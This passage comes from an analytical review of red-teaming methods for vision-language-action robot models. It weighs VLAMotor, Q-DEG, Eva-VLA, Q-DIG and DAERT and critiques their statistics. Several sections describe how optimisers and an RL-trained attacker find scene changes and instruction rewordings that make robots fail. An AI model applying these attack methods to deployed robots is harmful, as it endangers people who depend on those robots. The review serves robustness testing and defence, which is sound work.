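VLAMotor's repair stage produces a successful run for a scene in which the model failed:

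1. VLAMotor replays the failed run in the simulator, and a general-purpose vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, describes what went wrong and what the robot should have achieved at each stage.
2. The vision-language model writes a plan from a library of 16 repair skills. For a missed can, the plan might be to locate the can again, correct the grasp point, move above it and retry the grasp.
3. Conventional robot software calculates the joint positions and a path without collisions, and the simulated arm carries out the plan.
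4. VLATest's symbolic oracle checks the result. If the run failed, GPT-5-mini analyses the new failure and tries another plan, up to a set number of attempts.
5. VLAMotor adds each successful run to the original training data and trains the VLA model on the combined set.

The VLA model plays no part in producing the corrected movement. The repair stage provides demonstrations for scenes where the model has failed, without needing a human operator.

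The developers then generated 1,200 new scenes for the retrained models.

| Model | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 38 of 400 | 214 of 400 |
| OpenVLA | 39 of 400 | 233 of 400 |
| π0.5 | 15 of 400 | 236 of 400 |
| All | 92 of 1,200 (7.7%) | 683 of 1,200 (56.9%) |

The overall success rate rose by 49.25 points, but the two columns come from different scenes. VLAMotor picked the first 1,200 scenes because it predicted that the original models would fail in them, and the developers don't report how those models would have performed in the new scenes. If the new scenes were an ordinary random sample, a fairer baseline for RT-1-X and OpenVLA would be their 16.4 per cent success rate in the VLATest comparison. Their joint gain would then be 39.5 points instead of 46.25, which is still large.

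A second uncertainty is how the developers counted repeated tests, which they did not explain. To allow for randomness, they reran each failed test of the retrained models five times. If one pass in six attempts was enough, a model with a 20 per cent chance of success in each run would pass 74 per cent of its tests.

Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't show that training on failures is better than training on other scenes. A model poorly adapted to the simulated robot would probably improve after training on almost any correct demonstrations from it. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* trained π0.5 on ordinary demonstrations from RoboTwin's motion planner, without searching for failures, and the model's success rate on ten tasks rose from 0 to 90.8 per cent. To show that its search helps, VLAMotor would need to train the same model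 on an equal number of demonstrations from randomly chosen scenes and compare the results.

### The test on a Franka arm

For the test on a real robot, the developers generated another 80 scenes, 20 per task, and recreated them on a table with a Franka arm. They tested only π0.5, before and after the repair training.

| Task | Original π0.5 | Retrained π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
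| Move near | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Put on | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Put in | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All | 0 of 80 | 46 of 80 (57.5%) |

This before-and-after comparison is cleaner than the one in simulation because it used the same 80 scenes for both versions. With only 80 scenes, the retrained model's true success rate in such scenes could be anywhere from about 46 to 68 per cent, but even the low end is far above zero.

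The developers also cite the original model's 80 failures as evidence that VLAMotor's scenes are effective on real robots. The failures don't show this, because the model might also have failed in 80 randomly chosen scenes. The model is also a weak baseline, because another version of π0.5, the DROID version, was built for a Franka arm. When Gökmen and colleagues ran that version on a real Franka, it scored 32 per cent. Their tasks differed from VLAMotor's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but testing the DROID version in the same 80 scenes would show how much the repair training adds to a model already built for the arm.

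It is also unclear which simulated arm π0.5 trained on. VLAMotor names the Franka as its real robot but doesn't name the simulated one. If it used SimplerEnv's usual arms, the model learned from movements of Google's robot or the WidowX and then controlled a Franka, which would be surprising given how badly unadapted models did in *LAP*. If the simulator contained a Franka, the result is easier to believe. In *AffordSim* (2026), π0.5 learned four tasks from simulated data alone and completed 25 per cent of 40 runs on a real Franka, ranging from 40 per cent for putting a banana on a plate to 10 per cent for hanging up a mug. VLAMotor's 57.5 per cent is higher, but its tasks involved no pouring or hanging.

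## How Q-DEG searches for varied scenes that are hard but still solvable

FATE-VLA and VLAMotor pick their tests from scenes that a random generator has already produced. An optimiser can instead adjust a scene in small steps to make the robot fail. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) did this in LIBERO for three kinds of variation: the angle at which an object stands on the table (up to 90 degrees either way), the position of a bright spot of light, and the position of an everyday image, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. The optimiser ran for 50 rounds of ten samples to find settings that changed the model's actions as much as possible. OpenVLA-OFT failed 4.7 per cent of the time in unchanged scenes, 42.0 per cent with randomly turned objects and 67.6 per cent with optimised angles. The random and optimised figures were 25.6 and 48.2 per cent for the spot of light, and 21.2 and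 56.6 per cent for the image. The older OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of the time in unchanged scenes and 82.6 per cent with optimised angles. On a real Piper arm, with 50 trials for each kind of variation, the attacks on OpenVLA succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time on average.

For turned objects, random angles alone account for more than half of OpenVLA-OFT's extra failures. The optimiser's target is also questionable, because a good robot should change its actions when a mug's handle turns, so that its gripper turns too. Eva-VLA settles on a single cluster of settings for each kind of variation, so many of its failures will be near-copies of each other. Its angle limits keep objects from floating or sinking into the table, but an object that stands properly can still be impossible to grasp.

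Q-DEG tries to find scenes that differ from one another and that the robot could have handled. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, want to protect VLA models against minor shifts in object positions, lighting, textures and camera poses, and they describe each scene with 25 numbers. (Q-DIG, a sister method that Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, introduced, searches over instructions instead.)

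### Quality diversity search

A quality diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in some chosen property, whereas an ordinary optimiser looks for the single best one. It divides the range of that property into cells, together called an archive, and tries to find a good solution for each cell. If the cells were combinations of lamp brightness and can position, the search would look for a hard scene for each combination, such as dim light with the can on the left or bright light with the can on the right.

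One round of Q-DEG works like this:

1. The optimiser, CMA-ES, proposes eight scenes. In the first round they are small random variations on LIBERO's default scene.
2. A repair step moves objects in any scene that no longer fits its instruction.
3. The VLA model attempts each scene four times, and the share of failed runs becomes the scene's score. If all four runs fail, the score is zero.
4. Q-DEG assigns each scene to a cell of the archive and works out how much it improves on what the search has already found there.
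5. CMA-ES uses these improvements to decide where to look in the next round.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) proposes scenes by sampling from a bell-shaped distribution. After each round, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the proposals that did best and stretches the distribution in their directions. If the best proposals all had a bowl further left and a darker lamp, for example, the next ones will tend to combine those changes. CMA-ES needs only the results of the runs, so it works on a model whose internals the tester can't see. When it stops making progress, Q-DEG picks a cell from the archive and restarts CMA-ES around the hardest scene in that cell.

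### Cells made from the model's own activations

To keep its scenes varied, Q-DEG sorts them into the cells of an archive by activations rather than by brightness or position. These activations are the numbers that the VLA model computes just before it produces an action. Two scenes that look different to a person but produce nearly the same activations fall into the same cell, so the search gains little by finding both. VLAMotor uses similar numbers to find the training examples closest to a scene.

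There are too many activations to give each its own grid axis, from 1,024 for π0.5 to 4,096 for OpenVLA-OFT. Zhao and colleagues therefore sampled 32 scenes per task and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of activations that vary most from scene to scene. They kept the top two combinations and divided each into 100 steps, which makes 10,000 cells. π0.5 starts from random noise, which would scatter repeats of the same scene over several cells, so Q-DEG replaces the noise with zeros for this calculation only.

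The two combinations capture about half of the variation in the activations, so scenes that the model processes quite differently can still share a cell. Zhao and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### A threshold that rises with every visit

Without some correction, CMA-ES would keep returning to the cell with the highest failure rate. Q-DEG borrows its correction from a method called *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022). Each cell has a threshold $t$, and CMA-ES receives not the score itself but the improvement

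$$\Delta = F - t - \lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $F$ is the score, $\theta$ is the list of 25 numbers that CMA-ES proposed, and $\theta'$ is the list after repair. The threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards the score if the score is higher, and otherwise stays where it is:

$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1 \max(F, t).$$

Suppose a cell's threshold starts at zero and the search keeps finding scenes there that need no repair and fail in three of four runs. The first earns 0.75, the second 0.675 and the third 0.61. The eighth earns 0.36, less than a scene in an untouched cell would earn by failing in only two of four runs. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) explains, for an earlier version of the method, that a proposal can rank high either because its own score is high or because the search has found only weak solutions in its cell.

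The factor 0.1 sets the balance between improving the score and exploring new cells. According to *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), the method becomes plain CMA-ES, which optimises only the score, at one extreme of this factor, and a search that always favours new cells at the other.

The threshold may rarely affect Q-DEG's search. In the main experiments each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes at four runs each, so more than 92 per cent of the 10,000 cells must stay empty. Until CMA-ES has narrowed its sampling distribution, two proposals will seldom land in the same cell, and in a new cell the improvement is just the score minus any penalty for repair. Much of the variety may therefore come from the restarts, which spread the search over cells it has already reached. Running Q-DEG with the thresholds fixed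 at zero would show how much they contribute.

### Moving objects back until the instruction is true

In one of LIBERO's tasks, the robot must pick up the bowl next to the plate. If CMA-ES moves that bowl to the far side of the table, no bowl is next to the plate, and a robot that hesitates or takes another bowl has not made a mistake. Q-DEG's repair step moves the objects back until the instruction matches the scene again, and the model then attempts the task in the repaired scene.

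VLATest redraws bad placements, which is simple and works well as long as most draws are acceptable. A search that moves objects further and further from their usual places would have to reject more and more draws. Q-DEG instead repairs every proposal into a usable scene, and the last term in the formula for $\Delta$ steers CMA-ES away from proposals that need a lot of repair.

The penalty for small repairs is mild, however. CMA-ES starts with a typical change of 0.02 in each of the 25 numbers. If the repair moves one number by five times that amount, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01, while one more failure in four runs adds 0.25 to the score. CMA-ES can therefore keep proposing slightly invalid scenes as long as their repaired versions are hard.

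Repair also depends on a numerical definition of "next to". If the definition is too loose, the search may produce a scene with one bowl 15 cm from the plate and another 20 cm away on the other side. The scene would satisfy the definition, but a person might ask which bowl was meant.

### What the four-run rule throws away

An instruction can describe a scene accurately even when the arm can't reach the object. Unlike FATE-VLA, Q-DEG guards against this by counting a scene only if the model succeeds at least once and fails at least once in four runs. It treats a success as proof that the task is possible. Zhao and colleagues call such scenes "feasibly adversarial"; this report calls them "mixed scenes".

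This reliably excludes impossible scenes, but it also excludes many possible ones. If the model solves a scene 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all four runs fail is

$$0.9^4 = 0.656,$$

so Q-DEG throws the scene out about 66 per cent of the time. If a scene is solvable but this model never solves it, Q-DEG always throws it out.

The rule also changes which scenes the search prefers. For a scene with a true failure rate $q$, the average score is

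$$q - q^4,$$

because a scene normally scores its failure rate, but loses the full score of 1 whenever all four runs fail.

| True success rate | Chance that all four runs fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 37% | 16% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.10 |

The average score peaks where the model succeeds in about 37 per cent of runs. A scene it solves in 10 per cent of runs scores no higher on average than one it solves in 75 per cent. With eight runs per scene, the peak would move to a success rate of about 26 per cent, and Q-DEG would lose a scene with a 10 per cent success rate only 43 per cent of the time. However, the same number of runs would cover half as many scenes.

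A baseline in the paper's appendix suggests how many solvable scenes the rule can discard. Zhao and colleagues drew every parameter evenly from its full valid range, which often put scenes far from the default. In 3,200 runs, π0.5 produced 179 mixed scenes on average, OpenVLA-OFT produced 29, and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that picks its actions from a list, as OpenVLA does) produced none in any of three repeats. π0.5's successes show that at least a fifth of these scenes are solvable, but π0-FAST failed so consistently that the rule would have given every one a score of zero.

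The number of mixed scenes can't be used to rank models. π0-FAST has none in these results because it is too weak for the scenes, and a perfect model would have none either.

The scenes Q-DEG discards may include the most useful ones for a developer. If a model reaches for a familiar place every time, as Gökmen and colleagues described, it fails all four runs and Q-DEG records nothing. The tester could recover some of these scenes by trying them with another VLA model, or with the conventional motion planner that VLAMotor uses for its corrections, and keeping any scene that either can solve.

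The rule also requires that repeated runs of a scene can end differently. If neither the model nor the simulator had any randomness, the model would pass all four runs of a scene or fail all four, and every scene would score zero. Q-DEG found scenes with mixed results for all three models in the main experiments, so something must have varied between runs.

### Failures and variety on LIBERO-Spatial

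Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments on LIBERO-Spatial, ten tasks that differ in where the objects are. They compared Q-DEG with a method that draws random scenes close to the default and another that uses CMA-ES to maximise failures without an archive. They tested π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which complete 96 to 98 per cent of the default tasks.

All methods found hundreds of scenes where the models failed, but random sampling found few for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 because these models cope well with small changes. CMA-ES alone found about as many mixed scenes as Q-DEG, except for π0.5, where Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues think varied scenes help the search because a moderately hard scene in an unusual cell can lead to a harder one nearby that CMA-ES alone would never have approached.

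These counts include some scenes that are barely hard. OpenVLA-OFT fails 3.8 per cent of default runs. If those failures were spread evenly, it would fail at least once in four runs of a default scene about 14 per cent of the time, and each time the search would be credited with a mixed scene even if it had changed nothing. For π0.5 the figure is about 6 per cent.

To measure variety, the researchers used DINOv2, an image network that turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to pictures with similar content. They compared the opening images of the scenes each method found. Q-DEG's were further apart than either baseline's for all three models. The test is fair in that Q-DEG doesn't use DINOv2 in its search, but it measures how different the scenes look, which doesn't reliably show whether they expose different faults. For example, two scenes with different tablecloths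 can expose the same fault.

### Robustness after fine-tuning

Like VLAMotor, Q-DEG turns what it finds into training data, but it needs no planner or corrected movements. It trains the model to imitate the shortest successful run from each mixed scene. Choosing the shortest run probably filters out some of the fumbling that engineers found in many "successful" runs, although a scene with three failures has only one successful run to choose from. Because the model needs a successful run to imitate, it learns nothing from scenes it never solves.

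Zhao and colleagues trained one version of each model on the successes from each method and set aside a fifth of each method's mixed scenes for testing. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Test scenes | Original | Trained with random sampling | Trained with CMA-ES | Trained with Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Default | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| | From random sampling | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
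| | From CMA-ES | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| | From Q-DEG | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Default | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| | From random sampling | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| | From CMA-ES | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| | From Q-DEG | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Default | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| | From random sampling | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| | From CMA-ES | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
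| | From Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Q-DEG has the best average for each model, at 56.1 per cent for π0-FAST, 79.2 for OpenVLA-OFT and 80.9 for π0.5. But each method's average includes results on its own test scenes, which favours that method, so it is fairer to compare two methods on scenes that came from neither. On the randomly sampled scenes, training with Q-DEG beat training with CMA-ES for all three models. On the scenes from CMA-ES, Q-DEG beat random sampling for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 but lost for π0-FAST. Winning five of these six comparisons is good evidence that the variety helps, although some of the margins and test sets are small. For instance, OpenVLA-OFT's four results on randomly sampled scenes all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 96, which suggests only 24 scenes.

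The benefit depends a lot on the model. π0.5 gained 43.8 points on Q-DEG's scenes. π0-FAST gained 1.3 points there and 1.9 on the scenes from CMA-ES, so nearly all of its improvement comes from the randomly sampled scenes. It also lost 7.2 points on the default tasks, so the original π0-FAST would be the better choice for a robot that works mostly in familiar surroundings. Zhao and colleagues write that Q-DEG harms default performance less than the baselines do. This is true except for OpenVLA-OFT, whose default performance fell 2.4 points with Q-DEG and 1.4 with random sampling.

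This experiment includes the control that VLAMotor lacks, a model trained on successes from randomly chosen scenes. But it doesn't control for the amount of data. Each mixed scene supplies one training run, so a method that finds more mixed scenes also gets a larger training set. Training on equal numbers of runs would show whether Q-DEG's scenes are better for training or just more numerous.

The random baseline is also weak because it stays so close to the default scene. For π0.5, the researchers also trained a version on successes from the evenly drawn scenes in the appendix. They describe it as only comparable to the near-default baseline, but it averaged 75.7 per cent over the four test sets, seven points more than that baseline. On the CMA-ES scenes it reached 60.2 per cent, slightly more than Q-DEG. Q-DEG leads this simple method by 3.6 points when its own scenes, which favour it,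 are left out. A tester with a strong model could therefore get much of the benefit by widening the ranges of a random generator. This would fail with π0-FAST, because drawing scenes evenly produced no mixed scenes to learn from.

### Reaching for a bowl with a real arm

For the real-robot test, Zhao and colleagues used a Kinova JACO arm and two tasks, grabbing the bowl in the centre of the table and grabbing the bowl next to the plate. They built simulated copies of both tasks and trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each. Every search method then had 832 simulated runs to find scenes for further training. They also trained the original model for another 10,000 steps on its old demonstrations, so that none of the four versions had an advantage from longer training.

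Each version attempted each task 20 times on the real arm, for 160 trials in total. The researchers alternated between versions so that a change in the room's light, for example, wouldn't affect only one of them.

The version trained with Q-DEG moved its gripper to the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often went repeatedly to the same wrong place. In the plate task, the original model frequently headed for an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the version trained with CMA-ES often ended up to its lower right. Zhao and colleagues infer that these versions had learned fixed locations from their training scenes. The repeated errors support this, because a model that aimed badly would miss in all directions.

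Twenty trials per task are enough to detect only large differences. If one version succeeded 10 times and another 16 times, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The success criterion was also lenient. The robot had three minutes to get its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl and didn't have to lift the bowl, so the test covers finding and reaching the bowl but not the rest of the task.

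## How searches over instruction wording make robots fail

Q-DEG changes the scene and keeps the instruction fixed. A search over wording does the reverse. It tries to find an instruction that has the same goal as the original and describes the scene correctly, but still makes the robot fail. A simulator can detect the failure automatically, but deciding whether two instructions have the same goal takes judgement. If that check is loose, the search can produce many failures by slightly changing the task.

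The method in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) is the usual baseline. It gives GPT-4o a picture of the scene and asks for instructions that would challenge the robot's understanding of language. Instructions that make the robot fail are included as examples in the next request. The picture helps GPT-4o mention only objects in the scene, but it can't guarantee that the task stays the same. For example, the paper lists "Push the pink block further to the right on the shelf" as a rewording of "Push the pink block to the right" that made the robot fail. A person might reasonably push the block a different distance in the two cases.

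### Q-DIG and its eight styles

Q-DIG, the sister method of Q-DEG, also keeps an archive, but each cell holds one style of wording. The eight styles include rare vocabulary, slang, added adverbs and step-by-step directions. Srikanth and colleagues run the search like this:

1. Q-DIG takes an instruction from the archive and chooses a style to aim for.
2. GPT-4o receives the instruction, the style and an image of the starting scene, and writes five sets of ten new instructions. Q-DIG keeps the set whose instructions differ most from each other.
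3. The VLA model attempts the task several times with each of the ten.
4. GPT-4o decides which style each instruction belongs to. An instruction enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there.

If the robot succeeds with instruction $c$ in a share $p$ of its runs, the score is

$$J(c) = p(1-p).$$

An instruction's score in Q-DIG is highest when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Q-DIG therefore searches for instructions that make the robot unreliable, and an instruction with three successes in ten runs scores the same as one with seven.

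The scores in a sample Q-DIG archive, rescaled so that the maximum is 1, are 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 and 1.00. Two, three, four and five successes in ten runs would give exactly these values, so Q-DIG probably used ten runs per instruction. If so, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of discarding an instruction that works 10 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for an equally difficult scene in Q-DEG.

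The paper describes no separate check that a rewording keeps the original instruction's meaning. Srikanth and colleagues expect the score to discourage instructions that no longer describe the task, and it does exclude those that fail every time. But if a rewording of "put the bowl on the stove" could also mean putting the bowl beside the stove, a robot that chose each reading half the time would give that wording the highest possible score.

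In the Q-DIG study, 40 people also ranked instructions from three sources by how human-like they were. Q-DIG's came first, with an average rank of 1.67, against 2.10 for ordinary rewordings by GPT-4o and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming. An instruction can sound natural and still describe a different task, so this ranking doesn't show whether Q-DIG's instructions kept their original meaning either.

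The main experiment used LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that start from the same set-up. For each task and method, the researchers randomly held out two of ten generated instructions and ran each one 50 times. The table shows success rates in per cent before further training.

| Instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 96.8 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary rewordings | 90.3 | 90.7 | 28.2 |
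| Embodied Red Teaming | 66.2 | 62.3 | 18.1 |
| Q-DIG | 63.9 | 67.5 | 33.7 |

Ordinary rewordings lowered the scores of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 by only 6 or 7 points, while Q-DIG's rewordings lowered them by about 30. GR00T lost 49 points from ordinary rewordings alone, so a tester wouldn't need a search to find its weakness.

Srikanth and colleagues then trained the models on the existing demonstrations, relabelled with generated instructions. Training with Q-DIG's wordings raised the success rate on unseen Q-DIG wordings from 63.9 to 88.9 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, from 67.5 to 73.4 per cent for π0.5 and from 33.7 to 55.1 per cent for GR00T. The same training lowered GR00T's success rate on the original instructions from 77.0 to 64.8 per cent.

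Q-DIG was not consistently the best source of training data. Averaged over all the test instructions, it led only for GR00T, while Embodied Red Teaming led for OpenVLA-OFT and ordinary rewordings led narrowly for π0.5. Ordinary rewordings also helped OpenVLA-OFT most in SimplerEnv, raising its success rate from 37.0 to 60.5 per cent, against 52.2 for Q-DIG. In LIBERO-Goal, however, the same kind of training cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions from 97.4 to 62.2 per cent. Srikanth and colleagues blame overfitting to irrelevant quirks of the text. An unlucky training run could also explain the drop, and repeating the training would help to test this.

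### Four ways to ask for a push

The researchers also tried four of Q-DIG's wordings on a real Kinova arm, ten times each. The table shortens three of these wordings, but Srikanth and colleagues give the exact sentences.

| Instruction | Main change | Real arm | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "push the coke can" | none | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" | synonyms | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
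| A polite request to "move the coca cola beverage container with some force" | synonyms and structure | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Locate the coke can, reach towards it, touch it, then push it gently | structure | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Move towards the coke can, touch it, apply force, shift it forward, retract the arm | structure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The name of the object seems to matter most. The two wordings that keep "coke can" succeeded in 18 of 20 real runs, and the two that replace it succeeded in 5 of 20. The verb seems less important, because the last instruction worked every time without mentioning pushing. Some rewordings are also a little imprecise, since "move" permits lifting the can and a robot could "exert force upon" it by squeezing.

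After training on Q-DIG's wordings, the arm succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the "aluminum beverage container", up from none.

Four sentences are too few to be sure about the role of object names. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varies action words and object names separately in a much larger test. Of its 4,092 cases, 870 change only the action wording, 259 change only the object's name and 2,963 change both, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

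### DAERT trains a model to write the instructions

In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) present DAERT, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to reword instructions. The robot tries each rewording in a simulator, and the attacker earns a reward if the robot fails. An attacker trained in the ordinary way tends to find one trick and repeat it.

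DAERT's remedy, as a summary of the same title by Failure First describes it, is to value the start of a sentence by the average of everything that could follow. If $x$ is an unfinished instruction and $W$ is the set of possible next words, this amounts to

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} V(xw),$$

where the value of a finished instruction is its reward. Suppose one opening has four possible endings that all make the robot fail, while another has four endings of which only one does. An ordinary attacker could settle on either, because both can lead to certain failure. DAERT values the first at 1 and the second at 0.25, which steers the attacker towards openings that leave it many ways to succeed.

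Each rewording also has to pass three checks:

- **Format.** DAERT penalises text with foreign symbols or labels such as "Rewrite:".
- **Meaning.** A language model compares the rewording with the original and must give a similarity of at least 0.6.
- **Length.** The limit is 50 words.

The similarity model, stsb-roberta-large, was trained on sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). A score of 0.6 corresponds to a rating of 3, defined as roughly equivalent, with some important information different or missing. That is a lenient threshold for a test that is supposed to keep the task the same. The check also compares only the two texts, so it can't detect when a rewording describes the scene incorrectly. One rewording in Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility* turns a plain bowl and plate into a "matte-finished black bowl" and a "striped plate", but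 only the image shows whether the plate has stripes.

In LIBERO, DAERT cut π0's success rate from 93.33 to 5.85 per cent, and that of an OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO from 76.5 to 6.25 per cent. Failure First reports that instructions developed against π0 also worked against models in two other simulators without further training of the attacker, so they don't depend entirely on weaknesses specific to π0.

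### Whether "without disturbing other objects" is the same task

Many of DAERT's rewordings add requirements to the task. In one rewording of the task of putting the milk in the basket, the robot must orient the carton "correctly for insertion" and put it in "without disturbing any other objects on the floor". In another, for a task with a stove and a moka pot, the pot must be "centered and stable before proceeding".

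Strictly, these are different tasks. Let $G$ be the set of runs in which the milk ends up in the basket and $C$ the set in which nothing else moves. The original instruction asks for a run in $G$, and the new one asks for a run in both sets:

$$G \cap C \subseteq G.$$

A robot that knocks over the ketchup on the way to the basket has followed the original instruction but not the new one.

The failures are still informative. LIBERO's symbolic oracle checks only whether the milk is in the basket, and a run that leaves it outside is in neither $G$ nor $G \cap C$, so every failure the oracle reports is a failure under both instructions. Its errors are false passes, such as the run in which the robot knocked over the ketchup.

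In ordinary scenes with enough time, an added constraint is a fair test of whether the robot can finish the job. But a careful robot moves more slowly and might reach the step limit before it finishes. And if the carton is wedged between other objects, leaving it alone may be the best way to obey.

This rewording is a poor test of paraphrase because the failure might come from the synonym "deposit", the length of the sentence (29 words) or the added constraint, "without disturbing other objects". Testers could separate these causes by running the original instruction with only that constraint added, then the full rewording without it. Valle and colleagues' synonym relation should not apply to such cases, because avoiding other objects may require a different path.

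### How mild and severe results fit together

The published findings seem to conflict. In VLATest, rewording instructions cut the older models' average success in the pick-up task by a third. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks, found that wording had little effect on newer models. Yet Q-DIG and DAERT made newer models fail often by rewording instructions. Results for two closely related models, π0 and π0.5, show how much success depends on who chooses the words. The LIBERO-Plus figures here come from a rerun of its language tests in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026).

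| Source of the wordings | Model | Original instructions | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewordings by GPT-4o | π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Q-DIG | π0.5 | 96.8% | 67.5% |
| DAERT | π0 | 93.3% | 5.9% |

Much of the difference is between the average case and the worst. Suppose one rewording in 20 makes the robot fail every time and the other 19 are harmless. A benchmark with randomly chosen rewordings would report a drop of 5 points. A search that tries 60 of them, as Q-DIG did for each LIBERO task with most models, would find at least one bad wording with a probability of

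$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

π0's 5.85 per cent success rate under DAERT's attack measures how good the attacker has become at finding wordings that make the robot fail. π0 would do much better with an ordinary user's instructions. To estimate how much better, a tester needs wordings that nobody selected for difficulty. Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 participants to write a natural instruction for each of five tasks, 200 in all, but they report no success rate for these instructions. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues did test models on paraphrases written by people, in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*.

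The kind of rewording explains another part of the difference. In *SABER*, an attacker limited to small edits reduced success by 20.6 per cent across six models, far less than DAERT did with up to 50 words and added constraints. LIBERO-Para uses no search, but its paraphrases still lowered success by 22 to 52 points across seven model configurations, according to Failure First. Almost four fifths of LIBERO-Para's cases change the object's name, which fits the results with the Coke can.

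Models also differ in how well they handle rewording, and newer ones aren't always more robust. On LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions, Wang, Rao and colleagues measured success rates of 84 per cent for GR00T N1.7 and 67 per cent for FastWAM, a model that also learns from video how scenes change. The two had scored 98 and 97 per cent on the unchanged tasks.

Training may explain why rewording instructions affected OpenVLA less in VLATest than in DAERT. DAERT's version had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has a single fixed instruction per task, so any other sentence was new to it. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) found that the language in robot data is generally repetitive. But OpenVLA completed only 5.9 per cent of VLATest's pick-up scenes to begin with, so its success rate could not fall much.

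### When the robot isn't listening

Paraphrasing an instruction doesn't affect a model that ignores it. In many benchmarks, a model can ignore the instruction and still succeed because it can infer the task from the image. Srikanth and colleagues tried LIBERO-Spatial but found that the models could solve its tasks from the images alone, so they used LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction matters.

A benchmark that mixes tasks where wording matters with tasks where it doesn't can therefore hide a model's sensitivity to wording. If wording mattered in only a quarter of the tasks, a 40-point drop in those tasks would lower the overall score by 10 points, about as much as π0.5 lost in LIBERO-Plus.

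A third instruction exposes the problem. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* pairs the same starting scene with the original instruction, a paraphrase and the instruction for a different task. Three kinds of model would behave as follows:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the instruction | does the task | does the task | does the other task |
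| Ignores the instruction | does the task | does the task | does the original task |
| Knows only the training sentences | does the task | fails | does the other task |

Paraphrases alone can't distinguish a model that understands the instruction from one that ignores it. Some models do ignore it, since in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models' outputs stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or replaced with meaningless text. LIBERO-Plus includes a similar experiment.

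The same model can fall into different rows in different tasks. DAERT excluded π0.5 because it completed tasks even when told to take no action, according to Failure First. But in LIBERO-Goal, ten goals share one starting scene, so a model that ignored the instruction could complete only about 10 per cent of runs. π0.5 completed 96.8 per cent, so it evidently uses the instruction when the image doesn't show which task to do.

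*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) improved several models by training them on altered images and instructions. However, some of the text changes, such as injected commands, can alter the task. A model that learns to continue the original task anyway may gain robustness partly by relying less on the instruction. Giving the trained model another task's instruction would show whether this has happened.

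Tong and colleagues used DAERT to reword the instructions in LIBERO-Spatial, which cut π0's success rate to 7.4 per cent. If π0 can also solve these tasks from the images alone, it didn't need to understand the rewording, and the long, unfamiliar sentences must have disrupted movements it could otherwise make. Running π0 with an empty instruction, and then with an irrelevant sentence as long as the reworded one, would test this. If only the irrelevant sentence made π0 fail, many of the failures DAERT caused in these tasks would have little to do with misunderstanding.

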